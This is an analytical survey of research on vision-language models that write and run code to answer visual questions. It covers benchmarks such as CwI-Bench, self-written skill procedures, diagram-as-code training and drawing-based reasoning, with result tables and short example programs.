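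These gains are too large to dismiss, but they combine the effects of tools and training. CodeVision was trained on the same rotations and flips, some of its training pictures came from the same dataset as MVToolBench's, and the researchers don't report its scores with the tools switched off. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) distinguishes code that prepares a picture for the model to read, like CodeVision's, from programs whose output is itself the answer. CwI-Bench, a test built around computation, requires the second kind.

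## Code-with-Image: questions only a computation can answer

An agent that crops a photograph still has to read the answer from the crop. *Self-Evolving Code-with-Image Reasoning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies questions that no crop would help answer, such as how many pixels a photograph has moved. The model receives the image and a Python interpreter, but no object detector or other vision module. It writes a program that computes the answer from the pixels, then copies the program's printed output. PAL also takes its answer from the program's output, but the numbers it uses are given in the question.

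The model gets at most five steps per question. Variables persist between steps, and the sandbox returns both printed text and any pictures the program draws, so the model can look at intermediate results. The model gets no task-specific tools, but it can use general libraries such as OpenCV, a large collection of image-processing functions.

### Finding how far a picture has moved

In one task, software has shifted a square photograph cyclically to the right and down, so that pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge. The model must report the horizontal and vertical shifts to within 2 pixels each.

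The shift leaves a seam where the old right edge meets the old left edge. Take a single row of six pixels with brightness 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. After a shift of two places to the right, it reads 60, 70, 20, 30, 40, 50. Neighbours differ by 10 everywhere except between 70 and 20, where they differ by 50. Counting from 0, the 20 is at position 2, so the shift is 2. A program can do the same with whole columns and rows:

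```python
import numpy as np
from PIL import Image
a = np.array(Image.open("photo.png").convert("L")).astype(int)
across = np.abs(a - np.roll(a, 1, axis=1)).mean(axis=0)
down = np.abs(a - np.roll(a, 1, axis=0)).mean(axis=1)
print(across.argmax(), down.argmax())
```

The third line converts the photograph to greyscale. The next two compare every pixel with its left and upper neighbours and average the differences for each column and row. The last line prints the positions of the largest averages. For a photograph that has moved 171 pixels right and 201 down, the program prints `171 201`, unless the scene contains an edge sharper than the seam.

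Leaving out `.astype(int)` would make the results wrong. Python loads the brightness values as 8-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 255, so without the conversion 59 − 60 comes out as 255 instead of −1, and a darkening of one level counts as the largest possible jump. The program would still run and print two plausible numbers. Yang and colleagues identify this as an error that models make without detecting it.

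### Thirty tasks built from their answers

CwI-Bench, the benchmark that accompanies the study, contains 30 kinds of task in four groups.

| Group | Tasks | Example | Margin allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | 12 | Find the angle and zoom that turn one photograph into another | 3° and 0.05 |
| Perception and counting | 6 | Find the spacing of faint stripes over a photograph | 1.5 pixels |
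| Localization | 7 | Find the offset between two layers of printed dots | 0.3 pixels |
| Colour | 5 | Recover a patch's true colour after a camera has mixed the colour channels | 8 steps out of 255 per channel |

For each question, a generator chooses the answer first and makes the image from it, so nobody has to label the images. In the shift task, for example, it picks two distances and then moves the photograph by those distances. It also discards an image if a plausible wrong answer fits almost as well as the right one.

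*CwI-Bench* gives no partial credit. According to its dataset page, nine tasks require an exact match, twenty allow a margin of error, and one combines the two. A jigsaw answer may list 36 pieces, and one misplaced piece makes the whole answer wrong.

Each task has 60 images for learning, 50 for validation and 100 for testing. The test images come from a separate part of COCO, a large collection of photographs, so a model can't score well by remembering images from the learning set.

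### What the interpreter added

Yang and colleagues tested six models in three ways: without tools or extended thinking, with thinking only, and with Python only.

| Model | Neither | Thinking | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 12.9% | 25.0% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8.6% | 14.4% | 32.6% |
| gemma-4-26B-A4B | 10.8% | 11.5% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9.3% | 12.5% | 24.6% |
| gemma-4-12B | 9.4% | 10.6% | 15.1% |
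| Qwen3.5-9B | 7.2% | 10.6% | 11.1% |

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presents GPT-5.6-luna as the fast, affordable member of a series whose flagship is Sol, so luna is not OpenAI's strongest model.

Qwen3.5-9B scored only half a percentage point higher with Python than with thinking, or about 15 more correct answers in 3,000 questions. Python helped little overall because the model often wrote the wrong program, but the effect varied widely by task. Compared with thinking, Python raised accuracy from 0% to 21% at locating the brightest of several glowing spots and lowered it from 37% to 14% at counting faint ones.

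DeepEyes and Thyme each scored 1.9%, and their correct answers were mostly on tasks where looking is enough, such as counting colours. DeepEyes can only zoom, which doesn't help when the answer has to be computed. Thyme can write code, but its training focused on operations like cropping and rotating.

The experiment doesn't separate writing a program from running it, because the model never had to work through its own code. That would be hopeless for the shift program, which compares 262,144 pixels with two neighbours each. Python also gives the model the exact value of every pixel, which it lacks on its own. In one task, the model must name the colour of a patch marked by an arrow. GPT-5.6-luna scored 55% with thinking and 87% with Python. Once the model has found the patch, the program only has to look up a pixel, so this gain comes more from measurement than from reasoning.

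Running code doesn't prove that the code found the answer, either. Qwen3.5-27B ran code in 99.9% of its attempts, but a program can simply print a number the model has already chosen. In *Solve Vision with Code*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave three current agents 500 visual puzzles to solve by rendering short videos. Many of the programs drew an answer that the agent had worked out beforehand and typed in. Others measured the picture and could have solved another puzzle of the same kind. The agents scored between 0.89 and 0.92 out of 1, and neither kind of program reliably did better.

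On the shift task, Qwen3.5-27B scored 0% without Python, whether or not it used thinking, and 44% with Python, so a computation almost certainly produced its correct answers. GPT-5.6-luna scored 73% on the same task with neither thinking nor Python, so some of its 81% with Python may come from looking at the image.

### Where thinking beat Python

Yang and colleagues give results by task for four models. On three tasks, all four models did better with thinking than with Python. Each cell shows accuracy with thinking, then with Python.

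| Task | GPT-5.6-luna | Qwen3.5-27B | gemma-4-26B-A4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo a shift, then count shapes | 66% / 48% | 40% / 24% | 28% / 18% | 21% / 6% |
| Undo a shift, then measure an area | 48% / 32% | 29% / 3% | 17% / 16% | 11% / 6% |
| Reorder shuffled rows and columns | 8% / 6% | 19% / 8% | 8% / 4% | 13% / 2% |

The first two tasks combine easy computation with hard recognition. Once the program has found the shift, undoing it takes one line of Python. The model must then find textured shapes on a photograph, or measure how much of the left half they cover. In the measuring task, the shapes contain pieces of another photograph, so a program can't pick them out by colour alone. A vision-language model can recognise such shapes without an algorithm, but must then work out where they would lie after the shift.

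The best approach is probably a mixture, in which Python restores the picture and the model looks at the result and counts. The sandbox allows this, but Yang and colleagues turned thinking off whenever a model had Python. They wanted the code to carry the solution instead of hidden reasoning. This leaves one combination untried, shown here for GPT-5.6-luna:

| | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|
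| Thinking off | 12.9% | 43.0% |
| Thinking on | 25.0% | – |

With thinking off, Python adds 30.1 points. The results don't include Python with thinking on, so how much it adds for a model that also thinks is unknown. Choosing the better of Python alone and thinking alone for each task would give GPT-5.6-luna 45.4%, only 2.4 points more than Python alone. Any larger gain would have to come from using both on the same question.

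### Procedures written from failed programs

The same mistakes tend to recur within one kind of task, so Yang and colleagues had four of the models analyze their own failures and write instructions for later attempts. They call these instructions skills. Each model keeps up to six short skills per task and receives them in its prompt with every new image, while its weights stay the same. Each skill includes when to use it, a list of steps, and a description of an intermediate result to draw as a check.

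The model first attempts the 60 learning images. In each later round, it reads a selection of failed and successful attempts along with the correct answers and makes up to three changes to its procedures. If five rounds bring no improvement, it gets a sandbox containing the failed cases with their images, the correct answers and its old programs. There it can rerun a program, print intermediate values, and try a correction. The prompt includes an instruction to show that the correction works on at least two failed cases before editing a procedure.

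One such session on the shift task began with six failures and two successes. In one failure, the model had answered 312 and 348 when the correct distances were 370 and 413. The session's first step was to print the code from the successful and failed attempts to compare them. With the finished procedures from this session, Qwen3.5-27B's score on the task rose from 44% to 100%.

One finished procedure for finding the offset between two views of a photograph is 208 words long. Following it, the model finds distinctive points in both pictures, matches them, discards matches that disagree with the rest, and takes the median offset. As a check, the model draws the matched points on both pictures and looks at whether they mark the same features.

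The procedures go into use only if they raise accuracy on the 50 validation images by at least 3 points. One image is worth 2 points, so two extra correct answers are enough to pass. A harmful procedure can slip through such a loose filter. On a task about a translucent colour film, Qwen3.5-27B's procedures passed and then lowered its test accuracy from 39% to 29%. The overall results were still much better:

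| Model | Python alone | With its own procedures | With Qwen3.5-27B's | With GPT-5.6-luna's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 43.0% | 66.6% | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 32.6% | 55.9% | – | 40.3% |
| gemma-4-26B-A4B | 27.7% | 46.5% | 45.0% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11.1% | 30.6% | 34.5% | 17.9% |

With the procedures, Python also overtook thinking on some tasks where thinking had led. On the shape-counting task, Qwen3.5-27B rose from 24% to 82%, compared with 40% for thinking. Python could evidently handle that task, and the model had been writing the wrong programs. On the area task, however, it reached only 7%, compared with 29% for thinking.

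The comparison with thinking is no longer fair at this stage, because the models that reasoned in prose had no practice images. In *VisualCoding*, Liu, Jin and Li (2026) give a rough idea of how much practice helps without code. They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on four sets of visual puzzles. Two methods that used solved examples to improve the prompt of a model without tools each added 3.8 points. Three methods that wrote skills for an agent with tools added 3.6 to 4.9 points. Practice therefore helped about as much without tools as with them, at least when the lessons were written as text.

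### Borrowed procedures

Qwen3.5-9B did better with the larger Qwen model's procedures than with its own, so part of its difficulty was choosing the algorithm. Gemma did almost as well with the larger model's procedures as with its own.

Procedures written by GPT-5.6-luna, the strongest model, helped least. Yang and colleagues think these procedures contain steps that weaker models can't program reliably, which would explain why Qwen3.5-27B's average on the colour tasks fell from 32.4% to 24.4% when it used them. But GPT-5.6-luna also had only one run of eight rounds to write its procedures, whereas the open models had three runs of up to twelve rounds, with the best run kept. The study doesn't separate these two explanations.

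Models don't always write useful instructions for themselves. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks from fields such as finance and cybersecurity. Three agents wrote instructions, called skills, before they attempted a task, and then scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Skills selected by people raised the same agents' scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Some of the agents' own skills contained mistakes stated confidently, the agents didn't read others, and writing them took effort away from the task. The agents in *SkillsBench* had no failed attempts to learn from and no check that the skills helped, which may be why the results are so different.

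### Whether rerunning a failed program helps

To measure what the sandbox sessions contributed, Yang and colleagues repeated the learning process without them. In these runs, the model kept reading its old attempts when progress stalled. The table gives the gain over Python alone on the validation images, averaged over three runs per task.

| Model and tasks | Reading only | Reading and rerunning |
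|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, all tasks | +13.8 | +19.7 |
| Transformation | +7.3 | +20.2 |
| Perception and counting | +20.7 | +17.3 |
| Localization | +28.9 | +32.7 |
| Colour | 0.0 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, all tasks | +9.2 | +12.2 |

Reading the old attempts without rerunning code produced at least 70% of the overall gain for both models. This still relies on execution, since the old attempts include what each program printed and drew. Rerunning mattered most for transformation tasks, where a fault like the missing `.astype(int)` corrupts an array that the program never prints.

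The sessions also gave the model more opportunity to work on the problem, which may explain some of the extra gain. A session can last ten steps, while a round of reading is a single call.

Liu and colleagues tested feedback more fairly by giving Gemini 3.1 Pro the same number of tries at writing a program for each kind of puzzle, whether it saw the results of its earlier programs or started afresh each time. Feedback raised accuracy from 73.5% to 75.9% on TIR-Bench, a test designed for models with tools, and from 46.0% to 46.6% on MIRA, another set of visual puzzles. These averages understate the effect, because Liu and colleagues rewrote the programs for only five kinds of puzzle in each test and left all other answers unchanged.

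Feedback therefore has some value beyond allowing extra attempts. By contrast, Stanic and colleagues found that showing a model its failed visual program and the error message worked no better than asking for a new program. Unlike their model, Gemini also received the results on practice images with known answers.

Code suits this kind of learning because a program with no random steps gives the same output each time it runs on the same input. If a model adds `.astype(int)` and reruns the shift program on the same photograph, any change in the output comes from that edit. Changing a sentence in a chain of thought, by contrast, means regenerating everything after it, and other parts may change too.

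But the model could test its corrections only because it had the correct answers. The shift program without `.astype(int)` raises no error, so its output looks wrong only to someone who already has the right distances. On a new image, the model must rely on the check written into its procedure. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that self-correction gets worse when the critic misses the same errors as the writer, which may happen when a model checks its own program.

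Models can also make poor use of good feedback. *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that they stop improving before they reach their theoretical ceiling, even after several rounds of high-quality feedback. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), six small models became more likely to make a tool call again after it had failed. They repeated the failed call word for word in 19% of cases, mainly because its text was now in their context.

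Even a sound procedure loses something when it is only text, since the model has to program it again for every image. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini the same learned programs in several forms and measured its accuracy on TIR-Bench:

| How Gemini used the learned programs | TIR-Bench |
|---|---|
| No learned programs | 62.9% |
| A description in words | 69.4% |
| A function it could choose to call | 73.2% |
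| The program's output, from which it wrote the answer | 75.5% |
| The program's output taken directly as the answer | 76.3% |

The description in words gave about half of the full gain. The last two rows differ because Gemini changed ten correct outputs into wrong answers and corrected only four wrong ones.

### Questions that looking can settle

Yang and colleagues define a Code-with-Image task as one that only a program can solve at the required precision. A benchmark of such tasks can show how well a model writes programs, but not whether programs help with visual questions in general, because it is meant to exclude questions that a model can answer directly from the image.

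Not all 30 tasks fit the definition. GPT-5.6-luna scored 73% on the shift task without Python or thinking, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no amount of looking can determine the answer. The seams are often visible lines, and their positions give the two distances, so a model that can locate the lines precisely can read off the answer. Some tasks also accept imprecise answers. When a model has to find where a small detail came from in a photograph, the overlap between its box and the correct one need only be half of the total area the two boxes cover. In one example, the correct box spans 15% of the picture's width, so a box of the same size could be off sideways by 5% of the picture's width and still count.

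When a model answers wrongly without Python, it may have perceived the image too coarsely, so the error doesn't prove Yang and colleagues' claim that the model was missing a computation. Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) object in *MarrBench* that when code can read the pixels, the score mixes what the model perceived with what the code measured. In their own test, the model looks at an image and writes a program that draws the answer, such as the outline of an object. The program runs without access to the image, so it cannot measure the pixels.

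The best of ten models, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 65.2 out of 100. Every model scored 14.0 to 36.4 points higher on coarse features than on pixel-level accuracy. Some of that gap could come from clumsy drawing programs, but the gap suggests that models often recognise the right thing without locating it precisely. On CwI-Bench, models can make up for this by using Python to measure the pixels.

Tools add less on visual puzzles that were not chosen using such a definition. Liu and colleagues compared Gemini 3.1 Pro without tools to the same model as an agent with tools, before any learning. The agent scored 14.0 points higher on TIR-Bench, 5.0 higher on puzzles from computer games and 3.9 higher on MIRA. On PuzzleVQA, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, the model scored 93.7% with tools and 93.6% without.

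## Diagrams and drawings written as code

The programs in CwI-Bench measure existing pictures. A program can also describe a picture, as a few lines of plotting code describe a triangle. Researchers have models either convert a given diagram into such code and reason from the code, or write code that draws a new picture and then view the resulting image.

When either method raises a score, the cause may be the code, the picture, or the decision about what to draw, which the model could also make in prose. Code puts positions and lengths into text, which a language model can quote and calculate with. A picture can make it obvious which letter a circle and a line form.

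### The diagram, its code, or both

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Where Outcomes Change*, gave six vision-language models the 788 problems of MathVerse, a set of mathematics questions with diagrams. Each problem comes in five versions, with progressively more of the information in the diagram and less in the text. The models received the diagram, code for the diagram, or both. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had written the code using Matplotlib, a Python plotting library.

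| Model | Diagram only | Code only | Both | Gain from adding code | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 45.5% | 47.0% | 63.9% | +18.4 | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.4% | 51.2% | 60.6% | +11.2 | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.9% | 46.8% | 85.4% | +5.5 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 86.3% | 91.1% | +3.2 | 26% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 88.2% | 87.9% | 92.6% | +4.4 | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.3% | 89.1% | 93.0% | +0.7 | 9% |

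Every model did best with both the diagram and the code. The gain generally shrank as the models got better at reading diagrams, and Guo, Wang and colleagues conclude that code mainly compensates for weak vision. But better models also had fewer errors to fix, so the last column divides each gain by the share of questions the model got wrong with the diagram alone. By that measure, the gain does not decline steadily across the first five models, and only Gemini stands out.

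Gemini is also the only model that received what was essentially its own code. The other five received Gemini's reading of the diagram as code, and Gemini reads these diagrams better than any of them. InternVL3.5-8B would probably have gained from a plain English description by Gemini too, but the study didn't test one. Gemini gained 0.7 points, or about 28 of 3,940 answers, which suggests that code adds little when it contains nothing new to the model, though a model that is already right 92.3% of the time has little room to improve.

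The three open models, InternVL and the two Qwens, also wrote their own code and answered from it without the diagram. They scored 11.7 to 16.6 points lower than when they used Gemini's code. They may have misread the diagrams or made mistakes in the code, and the comparison can't separate the two.

*RECODE* (2025) reports that Gemini did 18% better with the code that had generated an image than with the image itself. The code contains the exact values, which a model must otherwise recover from the image.

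### How Code-CoT works

Guo, Wang and colleagues then trained a model to write the code itself while keeping the diagram. In their format, Code-CoT, an answer starts with a numbered Matplotlib program that describes the diagram. One of their problems has a triangle with AB = AC = 13 and BC = 10. Point D lies on BC, 2 units from B, and the question is how long AD is. A shortened program might be:

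```
1  A, B, C, D = (5, 12), (0, 0), (10, 0), (2, 0)
2  plt.plot(*zip(A, B, C, A))
3  plt.plot(*zip(A, D))
4  plt.text(1.5, 6.5, "13")
5  plt.text(1, -1, "2")
```

After a one-line plan, the model mixes ordinary reasoning with three kinds of action. A reference action copies the lines of code that support a fact, such as line 4 for the length of AB. An auxiliary action adds something to the figure, such as the midpoint M of BC at (5, 0). A coordinate action sets up a coordinate system with specific numbers.

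Because the triangle is isosceles, the line from A to M, the midpoint of BC, is perpendicular to BC, so AM = √(13² − 5²) = 12. The distance from D to M is 5 − 2 = 3, so AD = √(12² + 3²) = √153 = 3√17.

Software runs this code during training to check that it works. While the model is answering, no interpreter runs the code and the model never receives a picture drawn from it, so any benefit at that stage has to come from the written code, as in the simulated route of the three-route experiment.

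The starting point was Qwen3-VL-8B, which first learned to imitate 18,302 worked solutions, for which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the diagram code and DeepSeek-V4-Pro the reasoning. Reinforcement learning followed, with this reward for an answer in the correct format:

R = c + 0.3a − Ω

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a is the share of actions that are valid, and Ω is a penalty for faults such as repetition. An answer that breaks the format gets −1.

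A common training method, GRPO, samples several complete answers to a question and compares their rewards. Every token in an answer then gets the same credit or blame, including the tokens of a correct diagram program that happened to precede a bad argument. The version in this study, CE-GRPO, also restarts from the middle of an answer. It keeps everything up to a chosen step, samples four continuations, and scores each one by

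A = (R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. In the triangle problem, suppose two continuations add the midpoint and reach 3√17, while the other two wrongly assume that AD is perpendicular to BC and answer 12. If all their actions are valid, the rewards are 1.3, 1.3, 0.3 and 0.3. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the scores are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training changes only the probabilities of the text after the restart, where the good and bad arguments part ways.

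### What the code contributed to the gains

The next table gives the average over nine geometry tests and the results for two of them. Geometry3K contains ordinary plane geometry problems, and GeoLaux-mini has long problems that require drawing extra lines on the diagram.

| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | Nine-test average | Geometry3K | GeoLaux-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.0% | 64.5% | 77.3% |
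| Original, with a prompt asking for Code-CoT | 49.3% | 44.7% | 47.9% |
| After imitation | 69.6% | 53.3% | 84.2% |
| After imitation and GRPO | 72.6% | 70.3% | 75.5% |
| After imitation and CE-GRPO | 76.0% | 67.4% | 90.6% |

A model that hadn't been trained to use Code-CoT scored almost 19 points lower when asked for it. Some of that drop may be due to formatting, since answers without a proper closing block were counted as wrong. Still, writing out the diagram as code clearly doesn't help a model that hasn't been trained to do it.

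The fully trained model beat the original by 8.1 points, but it had also imitated two stronger models and trained on thousands of further problems. The study has no version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained on prose solutions to the same questions, so it can't show how much of the gain came from code. CE-GRPO's 3.4-point lead over GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of code either, because both used Code-CoT. Restarting from a chosen step should work in prose too, as long as the steps have clear boundaries.

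The different versions of MathVerse provide more direct evidence. Training raised accuracy from 39.9% to 55.0% when the information was only in the image, and lowered it from 69.9% to 69.0% when most of it was in the text. The share of visible facts that the model's diagram programs captured also rose, from 55% to 80% on 100 problems. The model evidently got better at reading diagrams, and practice at transcribing them is a likely reason, though practice at describing them in prose might have had a similar effect.

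Guo, Wang and colleagues also tested pairs of models in which one transcribes the diagram and the original Qwen3-VL-8B solves the problem. The average rose from 68.0% to 73.0% with a transcriber that writes formal statements about the geometry, and to 69.6% with one that writes drawing code. A transcription can therefore help without any training of the solver, and it doesn't have to be a program. The two transcribers were trained differently, so the gap between them may not be due to the notation alone.

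A program that reproduces a picture well may still be a poor basis for reasoning. *Beyond NL2Code* warns that a chart program can look right when rendered but contain the wrong data. *Coding DINO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that rebuilds images and videos as code, but all six of its tests score the reconstruction, so the results are not evidence about reasoning.

### Drawing to answer a question

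In the other direction, the model starts without the picture it needs. Menon, Zemel and Vondrick (2024), in *Whiteboard-of-Thought*, asked GPT-4o which lowercase letter is a circle with a vertical line touching its right side and going down. Reasoning in prose, it answered "b". They then prompted it to write drawing code, ran the code, and gave it the resulting image. A program for this question needs only a few lines:

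```python
import matplotlib.pyplot as plt
fig, ax = plt.subplots()
ax.add_patch(plt.Circle((0, 0), 1, fill=False))
ax.plot([1, 1], [0, -2])
ax.set_aspect("equal")
fig.savefig("letter.png")
```

The code puts the question into numbers, and the answer becomes easy only once the picture shows a "q". Menon and colleagues tested the method on ASCII art (pictures made of keyboard characters) and on directions for moving around maps of different shapes.

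| Task | Chain of thought | Drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Digits in ASCII art | 21.6% | 66.0% |
| Words in ASCII art | 27.2% | 66.4% |
| Japanese characters in ASCII art | 1.1% | 73.8% |
| Hexagonal map | 8% | 61% |
| Triangular map | 26% | 55% |
| Circular map | 25% | 41% |
| Square grid | 98% | 50% |
| Square grid turned by 45° | 51% | 52% |

When reasoning in prose, GPT-4o recognised words only in the two styles that spell them out in their own letters. It got none right in the other three styles, but scored 92.1%, 78.0% and 11.8% on them when it used code to draw the text. The code largely repeats characters that were already in the question, so most of the gain probably came from seeing the picture. Having the model answer from the code alone would have settled this, but Menon and colleagues didn't test it.

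When the ASCII art was rendered directly as an image, without generated code, accuracy on words was only 22.0%, lower than in prose. The model often read the individual characters instead of the shape they formed. So the picture has to be legible, and code helps partly by letting the model choose how to draw it.

Drawing can lower accuracy when a task is already easy in prose, as it did on the square grid. Positions on a grid are easy to track as pairs of numbers, and GPT-4o was almost perfect at this in prose. With drawing, it also had to read the finished map correctly, and its accuracy fell by nearly half. Misreading drawings was a common source of error on other tasks too. GPT-4o scored 80.8% on the original images of handwritten digits behind the ASCII versions, so even ideal drawings would have left many errors.

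### When the drawing program can also calculate

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2024) built the agent in *Visual Sketchpad* around GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and Janjua and colleagues later ran it with GPT-5 Mini. The model plans a sketch, writes Python to draw it, receives the result and decides whether to continue. On photographs it can also call object detectors and other vision modules, so the clearest evidence about the effect of drawing comes from mathematics and chess.

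| Task | GPT-4 Turbo | With sketches | GPT-4o | With sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum flow through a network | 32.8% | 96.8% | 25.0% | 66.3% |
| Whether two networks have the same structure | 62.5% | 97.6% | 50.8% | 65.3% |
| Whether a path connects two points | 66.0% | 97.6% | 96.1% | 98.4% |
| Whether a function is convex or concave | 57.0% | 77.3% | 87.2% | 94.9% |
| Whether a function is even, odd or neither | 80.5% | 71.5% | 84.4% | 94.7% |
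| Result of a chess game | 50.4% | 64.2% | 61.1% | 64.6% |
| Geometry problems | 37.5% | 45.8% | 62.5% | 66.7% |

The gains are largest on network tasks, where their cause is least certain. The models drew the networks with NetworkX, a Python library that can also compute a maximum flow or compare two structures with a single function call. A model could have obtained the answer from Python and ignored the drawing. The scores make this plausible. GPT-4 Turbo did much better than GPT-4o on the two hardest network tasks, although GPT-4o was better at using pictures such as depth maps. If reading the drawing were the main difficulty, one would expect GPT-4o to do better on those tasks.

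Hu, Shi and colleagues also gave GPT-4o's finished sketches to two weaker open models. On maximum flow, one model's score rose from 7.8% to 10.2% and the other's from 0.8% to 14.1%, both far below GPT-4o's 66.3%. On chess, the smaller model rose from 5.8% to 36.7%, but the larger one barely changed. The sketches contain some useful information, but the weaker models may have been unable to read it. The test therefore doesn't rule out a larger benefit for GPT-4o.

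For the geometry problems, the system received each diagram as both an image and Matplotlib code, so that the model could add lines by editing the code. GPT-4o's gain of 4.2 points may therefore come partly from the exact positions in that code. GPT-4o did choose sensible lines, since people who solved the same problems drew the same extra line 80% of the time.

### Figure It Out: printed results and pictures

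*Figure It Out* (Chen, Meng and Zhou, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model, FIGR, when to draw. FIGR starts from Qwen3-VL-32B and is given questions without images. It has up to three rounds in which it can write code and receive printed results and pictures. Besides rewards for a correct answer and the right format, it receives a bonus when the answer is correct and its code ran. The bonus is 1.0 if another model has judged that a diagram would suit the question, and 0.2 otherwise.

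One of their examples has two squares of equal area, with the centre of each at a corner of the other. The question asks for the area they cover together divided by the area of their overlap. FIGR drew the squares, but it also used Shapely, a geometry library, which can compute the answer directly:

```python
from shapely.geometry import box
first = box(-0.5, -0.5, 0.5, 0.5)
second = box(0, 0, 1, 1)
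print(first.union(second).area / first.intersection(second).area)
```

This prints 7.0 without drawing anything. To separate the two kinds of help, Chen, Meng and Zhou trained a version that could run code and receive printed results but not pictures.

| Version of Qwen3-VL-32B | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.2% | 43% |
| Original, with pictures from an image generator | 64.3% | 41% |
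| Reinforcement learning in prose | 73.3% | 46% |
| FIGR without the bonus | 70.0% | 49% |
| FIGR without pictures | 76.7% | 47% |
| FIGR | 79.3% | 54% |

On AIME 2025, the pictures added 2.6 points, less than one of its 30 questions is worth. The score without pictures is exactly 23 out of 30, which suggests one attempt per question, whereas the main results average 64 attempts. This difference may also explain why reinforcement learning in prose scores 69.2% in the main results and 73.3% in this comparison.

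BeyondAIME offers better evidence that pictures help. FIGR scored 8 points higher there than the version trained to reason in prose, and removing the pictures lowered its score by 7 points. The version trained without the bonus gives a rough idea of how much such scores vary by chance, because it stopped writing code during training and so ended up reasoning in prose as well. It differed from the prose version by about 3 points on each test, in opposite directions. The 7-point drop is larger than that, but it comes from a single attempt at each of 100 questions.

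On this test, Python without pictures added 11.5 points for Cheng and colleagues' larger model. FIGR's version without pictures gained only 1 point over prose, so it may have learned to use Python poorly. That would make the pictures seem more valuable than they are.

The pictures from an image generator did not improve accuracy. Nobody had checked their geometry, and the model couldn't revise them. Drawing code has the advantage of placing every point where the program specifies, although the program may specify the wrong place.

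### SVG drawings with the picture withheld

In *Multimodal Thinking with Renderable Programs*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained models to draw in SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics), a text format that lists the lines, shapes and labels of a drawing and that web browsers can display. Their system, SVGLM, adds lines to a geometry diagram. The model writes the SVG, software draws it on top of the original image, and the model receives the result.

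The training set has 8,000 drawings. Gemini 3 wrote each one by comparing a problem's original diagram with the diagram in its solution, and GPT-5 removed the inaccurate ones. People who checked a sample judged 79.5% of its drawings perfect and another 19.5% correct but shifted.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues tested the models on the geometry part of MathCanvas-Bench, whose scoring gives more weight to the later parts of a question. For comparison, they trained the same models on an equal number of prose solutions.

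| Model | Original | Trained on prose | SVGLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 14.6 | 13.2 | 23.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5 | 21.8 | 30.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 19.5 | 23.0 | 29.8 |

The Code-CoT study lacks this kind of control. SVGLM leads by 7 to 10 points, but the comparison is imperfect. GPT-5 received the full solution and the finished drawing when it wrote SVGLM's training examples, whereas it had to solve the problems itself when it wrote the prose examples. Part of the lead may therefore come from better explanations.

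In another test, the model did not see the drawn picture and had to answer from the SVG text alone. The totals differ from those above, so only comparisons within the table are informative.

| Model | No SVG | SVG text only | SVG and picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 10.7 | 19.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.2 | 23.8 | 26.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 21.4 | 23.8 | 26.2 |

LLaVA-NeXT made nearly all of its gain without the picture. For the other two models, the text and the picture contributed about equally. The picture's contribution may be overstated, because Chen, Zhong and colleagues tried three amounts of written reasoning in the training data, and these scores are the best of the three on the test itself. At the other two amounts, Qwen scored 23.9 and 23.4 with the picture, about the same as it did here without it.

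The gain from the text may not come from SVG either. To write the SVG for a line, the model must first decide which line would help, and in geometry that decision is often the hard part. A model that wrote "draw the perpendicular from D to AB" in prose might benefit just as much. In another test, the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B received both the correct drawing and a written instruction for making it, and its score rose from 18.8 to 34.0. The model wasn't tested with the instruction alone, so the result doesn't show how much the drawing mattered.

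### Whether SVG suits spatial reasoning better than Python

Chen, Zhong and colleagues argue that SVG is a better language for this purpose because it states every coordinate in the text. Python can hide positions inside variables and loops, which separates the code from the layout it produces. Suppose A is at (100, 100), B at (500, 400) and D at (450, 50), and the model wants to draw the perpendicular from D to AB. In SVG, the line is:

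```xml
<line x1="450" y1="50" x2="300" y2="250" stroke="red"/>
```

In Python, the model can leave the end point to the interpreter:

```python
A, B, D = np.array([100, 100]), np.array([500, 400]), np.array([450, 50])
t = (D - A) @ (B - A) / ((B - A) @ (B - A))
F = A + t * (B - A)
plt.plot([D[0], F[0]], [D[1], F[1]])
```

The SVG gives the coordinates where the perpendicular meets AB, (300, 250), so later reasoning can use them. But the model had to calculate or estimate them before writing the SVG, and SVG software will draw the line even if they are wrong. The Python code doesn't contain the coordinates, but running it computes them exactly. In PAL, the main benefit of code was that an interpreter did such calculations. SVG loses that benefit but makes the coordinates visible.

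The difference also depends on how people use the languages. Code-CoT's programs state the coordinates of their points even though they are written in Python, and a Python program can print any position it calculates. Someone writing SVG can move or rotate a whole group of shapes, and then the numbers in the text no longer match the positions on the page.

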